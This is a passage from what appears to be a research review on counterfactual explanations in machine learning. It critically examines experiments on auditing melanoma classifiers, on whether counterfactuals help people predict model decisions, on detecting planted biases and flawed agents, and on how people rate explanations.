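A classifier trained on shuffled labels cannot learn from them what melanoma looks like, so the audit should find nothing in it. The original negative control appeared to confirm this. Its largest response was 0.091, which is 0.023 times the median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers.

The control's scores were all small, and it had passed because they hardly varied. Across real photographs, they had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When Rahman and colleagues divided each response by the classifier's own standard deviation, the control's ratio rose to 0.47, well above the limit of 0.25.

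They then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels, for a total of 18. In the statistical test, 13% of the combinations of classifier, knob and starting values showed a significant positive response. Under the ranking rule used for the positive controls, four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

The test produced these results because it measures whether one classifier responds consistently across generated images. Any network that reacts to images may respond consistently when a lesion becomes darker, even if its training labels were meaningless. Generating more images would make the measured response more certain, but it would not show whether training on melanoma made a difference. To find that out, an auditor has to compare classifiers trained on melanoma labels with classifiers trained on meaningless ones.

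Rahman and colleagues therefore calculated a margin for each positive control by subtracting the largest response to any other knob from the response to the target knob, then dividing by the standard deviation of the classifier's scores. If the target knob raises a score by 6, the next-strongest knob raises it by 2 and the standard deviation is 4, the margin is 1. All eight controls for pigment network, all eight for vascular structures and seven of the eight for pigmentation had larger margins than any shuffled-label classifier. The four regression controls had margins close to 0, so their passes under the ranking rule mean little. Rahman and colleagues chose this measure after seeing the earlier results, so new controls would be a better test of it.

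### What the melanoma classifiers responded to

The shuffled-label classifiers are also a baseline for the audit of real melanoma classifiers. The table shows the average response of six real classifiers, in standard deviations of each classifier's scores, and the level that only 5% of shuffled-label classifiers exceeded.

| Knob | Average response | Top 5% level for shuffled labels | Melanoma classifiers above that level |
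|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | 1.01 | 0.88 | 5 of 6 |
| Regression structures | 0.78 | 0.43 | 5 of 6 |
| Vascular structures | 0.11 | 0.05 | 2 of 6 |

The response to the pigment-network knob did not exceed its level. These levels are rough because there were only 18 classifiers for comparison. Even a response larger than those of all 18 would have an estimated 1/19 (0.053) probability of arising by chance, so no single classifier could meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

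The pigmentation result has the most support. The response to pigmentation was about four times the average response of the shuffled-label classifiers. All 15 melanoma classifiers responded, including nine added with new random seeds, and so did all six classifiers trained on a different collection of photographs. The finding on regression structures is much less secure, because its controls were weak and the response was consistent in only one of those six classifiers. All these tests used the same diffusion model, so a peculiarity of its images could affect every classifier.

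The pigmentation knob also had a large effect on veil, so it is unclear which change the classifiers responded to. Rahman and colleagues estimated how much each measured change contributed to the response. Veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of it, while pigmentation and overall colour contributed more. All six classifiers also responded in the 31 of 128 image series where pigmentation changed more than any other sign. Veil is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the measured changes accounted for less than a third of the variation in the scores, so the classifiers may have responded to something unmeasured.

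For vascular structures, the side effects worked in the opposite direction. Increasing the control for these structures also reduced other signs, which lowered the melanoma score and hid part of the classifier's response to the vessels. When a control also changes other features, a near-zero result therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature being tested.

DeGrave and colleagues had also found that melanoma classifiers respond to pigmentation and colour, using different generators and mostly different classifiers. Dermatologists interpreted the images in that study, but it had no control classifiers trained to rely on a known medical sign. Rahman and colleagues had such controls, but without dermatologists, one of their results is hard to judge. The checklist treats an irregular pigment network as a major sign of melanoma and irregular pigmentation as a minor one, yet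 the classifiers responded strongly to the pigmentation knob and hardly at all to the network knob. This could be a fault in the classifiers, or the generated networks may look regular to a dermatologist, in which case a good classifier should ignore them.

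## Experiments on predicting a model's decisions

People can use counterfactuals to audit a model only if seeing the counterfactuals helps them learn how it behaves. Researchers measure this learning with simulation tests, in which people predict a model's decisions on new inputs. A model's simulatability is how well people can do this. Results so far seem to conflict on whether counterfactuals help, and much of the conflict comes from small samples and differences in what participants had to predict.

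### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first simulation tests to isolate the effect of explanations. In their forward test, each participant went through four stages:

1. Study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's decision.
2. Predict the model's decision on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
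3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the model's decisions on the same new inputs again.

In their counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the correct answer, the model's decision and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's decision on the altered version, then predicted it again after seeing an explanation of the original decision. Both tests measure an explanation by how much participants' accuracy changes between the two rounds.

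The explained cases have to differ from the tested ones because an explanation can reveal the model's decision. Anyone who reads "with a debt of 9.9, you would have had the loan" knows the model refused the loan. Hase and Bansal report that three earlier studies used the same cases for explanation and testing.

The test cases also need to include enough of the model's mistakes. One of Hase and Bansal's networks predicted with 83.5% accuracy whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. On a random set of cases, a participant who could always tell what people earned would predict the network's decisions with about 83.5% accuracy while knowing nothing about the network. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the network was wrong on half of them, which reduces this strategy's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the altered inputs kept the original decision, so always answering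 "no change" would also score 50%.

Finally, participants had to answer every question. If they could have skipped some, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs might have looked better than one that helped a little with all of them.

No group studied the examples twice without seeing explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain. But accuracy barely changed for most of the explanation methods, which suggests that practice made little difference.

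### Results with five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predictions were about a network that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the rest were about the income network.

One of the five explanation methods, called Decision Boundary, produces a counterfactual and a path leading to it. It generates many altered versions of the input and keeps those that receive a different decision. It picks the one with the fewest edits, breaking ties by choosing the one closest to the original in the network's internal representation. It then orders the edits by choosing, at each step, the remaining edit that least changes the gap between the two classes' scores. Participants saw the input after each edit and the size of this gap, so they could follow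 the input as it approached and crossed the decision boundary. If the path had more than four steps, they saw only the last four.

The other methods were LIME; Anchor, which gives conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same; a model that justifies each decision with a similar known example (a prototype); and a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the decisions on reviews and 70.7% of those on incomes.

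| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) | +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) | +5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (−6.0 to 13.4) | +1.7 (−8.4 to 11.8) |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 (−15.2 to 11.3) | +5.3 (−4.8 to 15.4) |
| Combination | +3.8 (−7.3 to 14.9) | +0.3 (−10.0 to 10.6) |

Only LIME's gain on income records is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same predictions by type of test, the prototypes also produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. But these are two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one if no explanation had any effect.

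The intervals are too wide to show that counterfactuals don't work. On income records, the Decision Boundary results are compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15, which would be more than LIME's estimated gain. The results don't show that LIME is better either, because a 6-point difference between the methods is well within the margin of error. The intervals are wide mainly because few people took part. Hase and Bansal collected 182 predictions for Decision Boundary on income records, but they aimed for as few as three completed tests for each combination of method and data, and predictions by the same person tend to be similar. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many participants.

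One of the failures shows why a counterfactual can be hard to use. The film-review network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict how it would classify the sentence with "bittersweet" changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The Decision Boundary explanation showed that the network would switch to negative if "bittersweet" became "sappy", "form" became "link" and "rich" became "unique". The network also classified the version shown to participants as negative, but only 7 of the 13 predictions made after explanations of various kinds were right, and no explanation method improved on the predictions made without an explanation. Hase and Bansal point out that it is hard to tell whether the two altered sentences are alike in the ways that matter to the network.

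Researchers still use this kind of test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase version in which both people and language models make the predictions. Using language models avoids the cost of recruiting people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanations. Correct predictions made this way don't show whether the explanations would help a person.

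### A gain with alcohol limits and none with insulin

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found that counterfactuals helped people predict an app's decisions. The app judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on five features: units drunk, weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full. The 127 participants first judged 40 people and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also received a counterfactual, such as the number of units that would have put the person under the limit. A second group received a causal statement, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group received only the app's answer. All three groups then judged 40 new people without feedback.

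Over both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal statements and 59.0% in the control group, which received no explanations. The difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant but small, at about two more correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either other group.

The app used a standard formula for blood alcohol, so the test can't separate knowledge of the app from knowledge of alcohol. But all three groups presumably began with similar knowledge of alcohol, so that doesn't explain the difference between them. A greater willingness to guess might explain some of it. In the training phase participants could answer "Don't know", which counted as wrong, so a group that guessed more often would have scored higher.

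Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found no such gain. Their participants imagined having diabetes and received advice from a fictitious system on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Each case listed three factors, such as temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group received rules, much like counterfactuals, that gave a value of the decisive factor at which the advice would have been different. Another group received two similar past cases, one with the same advice and one with different advice. A control group received no explanation.

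After 18 cases, the 45 participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. The rules made people better at naming the factor that decided the advice, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions. Most participants who had received explanations said they found them hard to apply to new situations. Van der Waa and colleagues also suspect that the task was too intuitive, since people without explanations already named the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

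All three experiments are compatible with a small benefit, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Hase and Bansal's estimate for counterfactuals on income records, a gain of 5.3 points, is slightly larger than the 4.6 points that Warren and colleagues found. Warren's result is statistically significant and Hase and Bansal's is not, because Warren had about 40 people in each group. Van der Waa and colleagues had only 15 in each group. If their participants' scores varied as much as those in Warren's experiment, a comparison between two groups of that size would miss a gain of 4.6 points about two times in three.

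### Close and plausible counterfactuals in a game

The kind of counterfactual that researchers choose may also affect what people learn. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones in a game called the Alien Zoo. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model turns each meal into a growth rate between 0 and 2, which multiplies the size of the pack. In the model's training data, one plant makes the pack grow, but only if the meal also contains a suitable amount of either of two others. Players don't know this rule and have 12 rounds to discover what works.

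After every second round, players saw meals that would have produced better results. One group saw the meals closest to what they had chosen, while the other saw only meals from the model's training data, which is a simple way to make counterfactuals plausible. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible meals to be more helpful because they would give players a better idea of the data.

The opposite happened. Among the 74 of 100 players who passed the checks for attention and effort, the group that saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change may seem more natural to people, take less mental effort, or motivate them by making them feel they just missed. A small change also makes it easier to see which plant made the difference.

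The timing of the advantage is weak evidence of when players learned. Because the growth rate multiplies the existing pack, a good meal in round 5 still affects the number of aliens in round 12. The experiment also had no group without explanations, but *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), by the same researchers, found that players performed better with counterfactuals than with no explanation.

But a player can do well in this game without being able to predict the model. The counterfactual for the last meal is a better meal, so copying it is a good strategy even for someone who doesn't know why it works. When Kuhl and colleagues asked players which of the five plants mattered, those who had seen the closest counterfactuals classified 2.85 correctly on average, not significantly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Players who had seen plausible counterfactuals averaged 3.21, which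 was significantly better than guessing, although the two groups did not differ significantly.

### Counterfactuals that may weaken generalisation

A counterfactual could also draw people's attention away from the features it doesn't mention. John-Mathews found preliminary evidence of this in his experiment with 400 French adults. Participants imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan on the basis of six pieces of information. The counterfactual group learned what changes to the loan's amount and duration would have led to approval. Everyone then answered whether two other features, having life insurance and having more approved loans in the past, would have helped.

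People who saw counterfactuals got 0.56 of the two questions right on average, compared with 0.78 for people who received no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals distracted people by drawing their attention to the two features they could change, and warns that a company could exploit this to withhold information.

The evidence for this is weak. If everyone had guessed between "better" and "worse", the average would have been about 1, but participants could also answer "I don't know", which scored zero. The counterfactual group may have chosen that answer more often because it was more aware of what it didn't know, and the published averages don't distinguish this from giving more wrong answers. The p-value of 0.02 comes from one of 18 comparisons with the group that had no explanation, and John-Mathews did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

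### Interval counterfactuals and house prices

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, work better than point counterfactuals, which give a single value. The 236 participants worked with a model that estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area, garden size and year of construction. They received either no explanation, feature importance scores from SHAP, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Both kinds of counterfactual showed changes that would have lowered the model's estimate by about €50,000.

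The experiment had three parts, and the last part hid three of the ten features in half of its cases. The table shows where an explanation made a significant difference compared with no explanation.

| Cases | What participants saw | What they did | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The house, the model's estimate and any explanation | Estimated the true price | Intervals reduced errors |
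| 20 | The house | Estimated the true price and the model's estimate | None |
| 15 | The house | Chose whether the model or they themselves would estimate the price | Intervals led people to choose the model more often |
| 15 | The house, with three features hidden | The same | None |

The second row shows the simulation test. Participants had seen 20 of the model's estimates before it, and they saw another after each answer, with an explanation if their group received one. Even so, no kind of explanation made them better at predicting the model's estimates.

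The data don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that their results "firmly establish the superiority of interval-based explanations". On the standardised scale used for errors in the first part, intervals reduced the error by 0.164 compared with no explanation, and points reduced it by 0.123. The effect of intervals was statistically significant, and the effect of points narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.079). But showing that intervals are better than points requires a significant difference between those two groups. The estimated difference is only 0.041, and Röber and colleagues report that the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

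It is also doubtful that the first part measured understanding. Participants could see the model's estimate while they made their own, so they could reduce their errors by staying close to it if it was usually better than their own guess. In the last part, people who made their own estimates did tend to be further from the true price than the model. Both benefits of intervals may therefore have arisen because people who saw them relied on the model more. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by asking people to predict the model's decision and including many cases where the model was wrong.

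### More reliance is not better judgement

Relying on a model more often helps people only when the model is right. In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 other participants 30 test cases in which the insulin system was right about two-thirds of the time. Suppose the advice is right in 20 of the 30 cases and a participant follows it in 24. The participant makes 26 correct decisions if the advice is wrong in all six of the remaining cases, but only 14 if it is right in all six. The share of advice followed is the same either way, so it can't show whether people know when to trust the system.

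Participants who received explanations, whether rules or past cases, followed the system's advice significantly more often than those who received none, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. The explanations had this effect even though all participants had learned in a practice session that the system made mistakes.

The house-price experiment can't show whether the additional reliance was justified, because Röber and colleagues used a single model with fixed accuracy. They acknowledge that an experiment would have to vary the accuracy to find out. Whether reliance is justified matters in an audit. If counterfactuals made a lender's staff more willing to accept the decisions of the loan model that wrongly rewards debt, the staff would approve more applicants who should be refused.

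### Learning a local fact or a general rule

People need a general rule to predict a model's decisions on unfamiliar inputs, but a counterfactual is a fact about one input. For example, the first loan model refused an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15, but would have approved them with a debt just under 10. From this alone, the reader can infer little about an applicant with an income of 50. A second refused applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, would have been approved with a debt just under 15. Together, the two counterfactuals suggest that every extra 10 of income allows another 5 of debt, so the reader can correctly predict that the model would approve someone with an income of 50 and a debt just under 20.

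Two counterfactuals are enough here because the boundary is a straight line, and two points determine a line. With ten features, determining a flat boundary takes at least ten points, which the reader also has to remember and combine. If the boundary is curved, ten points are not enough. This may be why the film-review explanations were so hard to use, since each word is a separate feature and the effect of a word can depend on the others.

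The number of features can't fully explain whether explanations help people predict a system's decisions. The insulin cases listed only three factors each, fewer than the five in the alcohol app, yet the explanations did not significantly improve predictions. But the insulin system had six rules in total, and participants had only 18 cases to learn them from.

The tasks also differed in how useful a local fact was. Warren and colleagues told participants which feature to consider in each test case, and they chose cases where changing that feature alone could alter the decision. It therefore helped to know roughly how much one more drink or a full stomach mattered, even without a rule that combined all five features. In the Alien Zoo, a local fact was enough to choose a better meal. John-Mathews asked about features that the counterfactuals had left out, so a local fact about the loan's amount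 or duration did not help.

Simple features may make it easier to form a rule. In the alcohol experiment, people predicted more accurately when the question was about gender or a full stomach, which have two possible values each, than when it was about weight or the length of the drinking period, which took dozens of values. Their accuracy also rose between training and testing for the two simple features but not for the others. This improvement occurred whether or not they had seen counterfactuals, so experience with the app's answers was enough to produce it.

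A yes-or-no decision also differs from a house price in that it shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, so a counterfactual adds a good deal by showing where the boundary lies. The participants who estimated house prices saw the model's exact figure for every house, even if they received no explanation. They could compare a large house with a small one and see how the figure changed, so a counterfactual could add less.

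Hase and Bansal's two tests compare local and general learning most directly, because people predict the model's output for an altered version of the explained input in the counterfactual test and for different inputs in the forward test. The Decision Boundary method raised accuracy by 2.5 points in the counterfactual test and lowered it by 0.9 points in the forward test. This would be expected if people learn local facts, but both figures have a margin of error of about 12 points.

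John-Mathews also gave one group a general rule, a points system in which each feature added or subtracted points and the bank approved the loan if the total passed a threshold. On average, this group answered 1.22 of the two generalisation questions correctly, more than twice as many as the counterfactual group. However, the points system came from a simple linear model, and there is usually no such rule for a neural network.

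## Experiments on finding faults and rating explanations

An auditor can find a fault in a model by noticing that it relies on something it shouldn't, without being able to predict all its decisions. Some experiments test whether people can do this by giving them a model with a known fault. Others ask people to choose between explanations or rate them, which is easier to run because nobody has to establish a right answer. But people often don't give good ratings to the explanations that help them find faults, so good ratings are not reliable evidence that an explanation is useful.

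### Invented animals with planted biases

Sixt and colleagues trained their invertible network on pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. In a narrow range of leg positions the two animals are equally common, so a network can gain accuracy there only by using other clues.

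The researchers planted one such clue in the animals' colour. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. They also built Stretchies with clear legs mostly from rounded blocks and Peekies with clear legs mostly from cubes, but block shape did not indicate the class when the legs were ambiguous. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

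A bias in the data doesn't always become a bias in the network, so the researchers checked for one by changing one attribute at a time and rerunning the network.

| Attribute changed | Decisions that changed | Change in score explained by a linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 75% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 31% |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 1% |

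The last column shows how consistently an attribute pushes the score in one direction. Bending the animal altered almost as many decisions as changing its blocks, but in no consistent direction. The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant and the other attributes as irrelevant, although an "irrelevant" attribute can still affect a decision.

The 240 participants all had academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Each person saw the network's behaviour in one of three forms:

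- Sorted images, arranged in five columns according to the network's score, with no further explanation
- Counterfactuals, with each row showing one image that changed gradually as its score moved from one class towards the other
- Concepts, which software had found in the network's internal activations, with each row showing example images and highlighting the matching regions

Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the share of correct answers from the other 192.

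| Attribute | Right answer | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than sorted images (p = 0.44). They did significantly better for leg position and colour, and significantly worse for background. The researchers hadn't planned these single-attribute comparisons before collecting the data, so these results are weaker evidence than the overall result, even after a correction for the number of tests.

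The colour result matters most to an auditor because the colour bias was hard to see. In a preliminary study with sorted images, only 49% of participants found it. Many people expected every image to fit the rule, so they concluded from a few blue Stretchies that colour was irrelevant. Counterfactuals may help people avoid this mistake because they show the same animal changing colour as its score changes.

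The errors about the background came from slight changes to it in the counterfactuals. Using a second network trained to measure each attribute, the researchers found that the counterfactuals altered the background by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who noticed the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, which would account for nearly all the wrong answers. This was a favourable case for counterfactuals because the classifier itself generated the images, without a separate generative model.

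Concepts misled about four in five people into judging the background relevant. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so it couldn't separate colour from shape. Counterfactuals would have looked very successful if the experiment had compared them only with concepts. The sorted images show that people can learn most of the same things by looking at a network's inputs and outputs. Sixt and colleagues give the real example of ordinary users discovering that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

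In their pilot studies, people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so the main study asked about relevance instead. The researchers give no figures for this, and people might be stricter about a lender's model, since misclassifying a Peeky harms nobody. Still, someone can find a bias without regarding it as a reason to reject the model.

### Judging whether a decision was fair

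In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied a decision with higher stakes. They trained a logistic regression model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using a Florida dataset with a known racial bias. The model is linear, so it is much simpler than a neural network. Its inputs were the defendant's race, age and criminal record, and the seriousness of the charge.

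The researchers asked 160 online workers in the United States to each rate the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Every worker saw one of four kinds of explanation: the weight of each feature, statistics about the training data, similar past cases, or counterfactuals that changed one feature at a time. According to one counterfactual, the software would have made the opposite prediction about a defendant called Nolan if he had been white.

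Each worker rated six cases, including two chosen from a group in which changing race alone reversed the original model's prediction. Workers rated these cases as less fair than the others. The gap was significantly larger with counterfactuals than with feature weights, which suggests that counterfactuals made the unequal treatment of particular defendants easier to see.

However, about a third of the workers considered it fair or neutral to use race in such predictions, and the counterfactuals about race did not lower their ratings. This finding is tentative because the effect of the workers' views on race was borderline (p = 0.05), and Dodge and colleagues arrived at their final statistical model after trying several personal characteristics and simplifying. But it fits the pilot observation about biased animal classifiers. A counterfactual can show that a decision depends on race, but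 whether a person calls that a fault depends on their existing beliefs about using race.

The counterfactuals also didn't reveal most of the model's bias. Race had a coefficient of 0.177, and the score in a logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds. Changing race alone can therefore reverse a prediction only if the score is within 0.177 of zero, meaning the predicted outcome has a probability between 50% and about 54%. The same coefficient applied to every other defendant, but their counterfactuals didn't include race. One worker who saw counterfactuals from this biased model wrote, "The rationale is so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair".

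In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus information about bias. The researchers produced that information with a random number generator, so the experiment tests how people react to being told about bias, not whether real explanations would reveal any.

### A game-playing agent with a blind spot

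The strongest result in favour of counterfactuals comes from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). The researchers studied two agents, or models that choose a series of actions, playing the arcade game Space Invaders. They trained one agent normally and hid the player's own ship from the other. The flawed agent scored almost as well as the normal one, and its flaw was hard to notice from its play.

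Sixty people without expertise in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one had a malfunction. They then studied ten counterfactuals for each agent. Each counterfactual showed a screen from the game, a changed screen on which the agent would have acted differently, and the differences highlighted. Half of the participants saw changed screens drawn by a generative model, and the other half saw real screens that the researchers chose from 25 million recorded ones as the closest in the agent's internal representation. After seeing a chart of their notes about what each agent paid attention to, participants again said which agent had a malfunction.

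| Answer | Generated screens, before | Generated screens, after | Real screens, before | Real screens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With generated screens, the share of correct answers rose from 57% to 90%, and the share of people who could name what the flawed agent was blind to rose from 0% to 60%. With real screens, the share of correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, which was not a statistically significant drop. One passage in the paper claims a significant improvement for real screens too, but the counts contradict it. The p-value given there matches a test for any change in the pattern of answers, and the main change was that more people couldn't tell.

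Both groups answered the question twice, so practice can't explain the difference between them. The real screens were plausible but often very different from the original. Some contained extra aliens or showed a restarted game, and in one the ship had moved, which hid the fault. The generated screens were less realistic (people rated them 4.0 out of 6, against 5.0 for real ones), but they stayed close to the original and never changed the position of the flawed agent's ship. Close counterfactuals also did better than plausible ones in Kuhl and colleagues' alien-feeding game.

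This success would be harder to reproduce in a real audit because the researchers adjusted the generative model for the flawed agent to make its changes easier to see. An auditor who didn't know which agent was flawed couldn't make that adjustment, which may itself have helped people tell the agents apart.

Later experiments with other agents and tasks had mixed results. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), counterfactuals helped people identify the strategies that agents followed, but did not help them choose the right agent for a given job. In *ACTER* (2024), some people saw how different earlier actions could have prevented a failure, while others saw only which actions were responsible. The first group was no better than the second at finding and correcting the mistake in new crashes shown without explanations.

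*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a clearer benefit. Its method generates an earlier state of the environment from which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. People who saw these states were significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. This task may have been easier than ACTER's, which required people to connect an outcome with a long chain of earlier events. Finding the fault in the blind Space Invaders agent didn't require this either, because a single pair of screens could reveal it.

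### Which counterfactuals borrowers prefer

Researchers can find out whether people like an explanation without planting a fault. They commonly evaluate counterfactuals with automatic metrics, assuming these reflect what people want. The most common metric is proximity, the distance from the original input, usually with each feature's change divided by that feature's range. A weighted version also multiplies each change by how hard that feature is to change. Suppose incomes span a range of 100 and debts a range of 50. For the first loan model's applicant, raising income by 10 and cutting debt by 5 each have a proximity of 0.1. For someone who finds income three times as hard to change as debt, the weighted figures are 0.3 and 0.1.

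Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 online workers to imagine being refused a loan in each of 20 cases. For each case, the workers chose between two sets of changes that would have got them the loan. They chose the set with better proximity in 63.81% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the set that changed fewer features in about 69%.

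The figure of 63.81% comes only from pairs the researchers selected because plain proximity favoured one option and a weighted version favoured the other, so it doesn't measure how often proximity agrees with people in general. The workers sided with the researchers' own weights in only about 36% of cases. One worker, for example, would rather have moved to a government job than borrowed less.

The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, they used 25 choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In the second, 80.2% of people's choices matched the option favoured by their own estimated weights. People also rejected changes beyond certain limits. One participant ruled out income rises of more than 20% because they would require a new job. Rounding the numbers made no difference.

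A model that combined the personal weights and limits predicted 27 of 32 choices, although the researchers developed and tested it on the same people's answers.

Preferences like these are good evidence about recourse but poor evidence about fault-finding. A borrower won't make a change they find unacceptable, but knowing that a new job is hard to get doesn't help an auditor understand how the lender's model works. Choudhury and colleagues also discarded counterfactuals with implausible or counterintuitive changes before anyone saw them. For the loan model that rewards debt, that rule would presumably have removed "borrow a little over £5,000 more", which is the explanation that exposes the fault.

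### Standard metrics and people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic metrics with people's ratings. The study used 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated people's obesity levels and predicted heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals, judging whether the model's decision seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

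Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one of the seven metrics, the trust score, correlated significantly with the average of these five ratings. The trust score compares the counterfactual's distance from real examples of its new class with its distance from examples of other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six metrics, including proximity and the number of features changed, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

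The correlations also differed across the three datasets. For mushrooms, proximity and the number of changes had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

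The direction of these preferences is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper doesn't report whether the researchers reversed the numbers before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms, and the conclusions for obesity are also the wrong way round. Either way, the metrics had no consistent relationship with the ratings.

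Combining metrics hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and every kind they report results for did worse on average than guessing the mean rating. In their detailed example, the best combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best of many attempts on only 25 counterfactuals. With so few counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so weaker ones may exist.

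The ratings may not distinguish well between different qualities of an explanation. Answers to the five questions were so closely related that a single underlying dimension accounted for 74% of their variation. One question was about the model's decision, not the explanation, so people may have rated an explanation highly partly because they agreed with the decision. That would be a serious drawback in an audit of a model that is sometimes wrong.

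### Counterfactuals that people draw themselves

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make their own counterfactuals instead of giving ratings. They gave 42 computer-science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. They told the students the network's label and the correct one, and the students then used a simple drawing tool to help the network label the image correctly. Another five students did the same with 30 rough sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

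The researchers compared the results with those of four algorithms, including Wachter's. For the digits, three of the algorithms made significantly smaller changes than the students did. The fourth, Revise, searches the codes of a generative model. Its changes were about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the distance measure. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Their edits were smaller than the other students' but larger than those of the three algorithms.

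The students' edits also had a clearer meaning. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, the students added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels almost invisibly. The network was much more confident about the students' digits, with an average probability of 0.94, versus 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' versions. The students' images were also closer to typical examples of the correct class in the network's internal representation.

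Part of this difference may arise because the researchers averaged all the students' versions of each picture before comparing the result with the algorithms' versions. Averaging tends to remove individual quirks and leave a more typical image. The task also encouraged large edits, because the students were trying to correct a label and got no feedback from the network showing where its decision changed.

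Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical examples, but the students in their study never chose between explanations or rated them. The students' drawings show what people think should make a picture a helicopter, while a computed counterfactual shows what change is enough for the network to classify it as one. An auditor needs both to notice when the network behaves unintuitively, for example by ignoring the rotor blades or responding to a handful of faint pixels.

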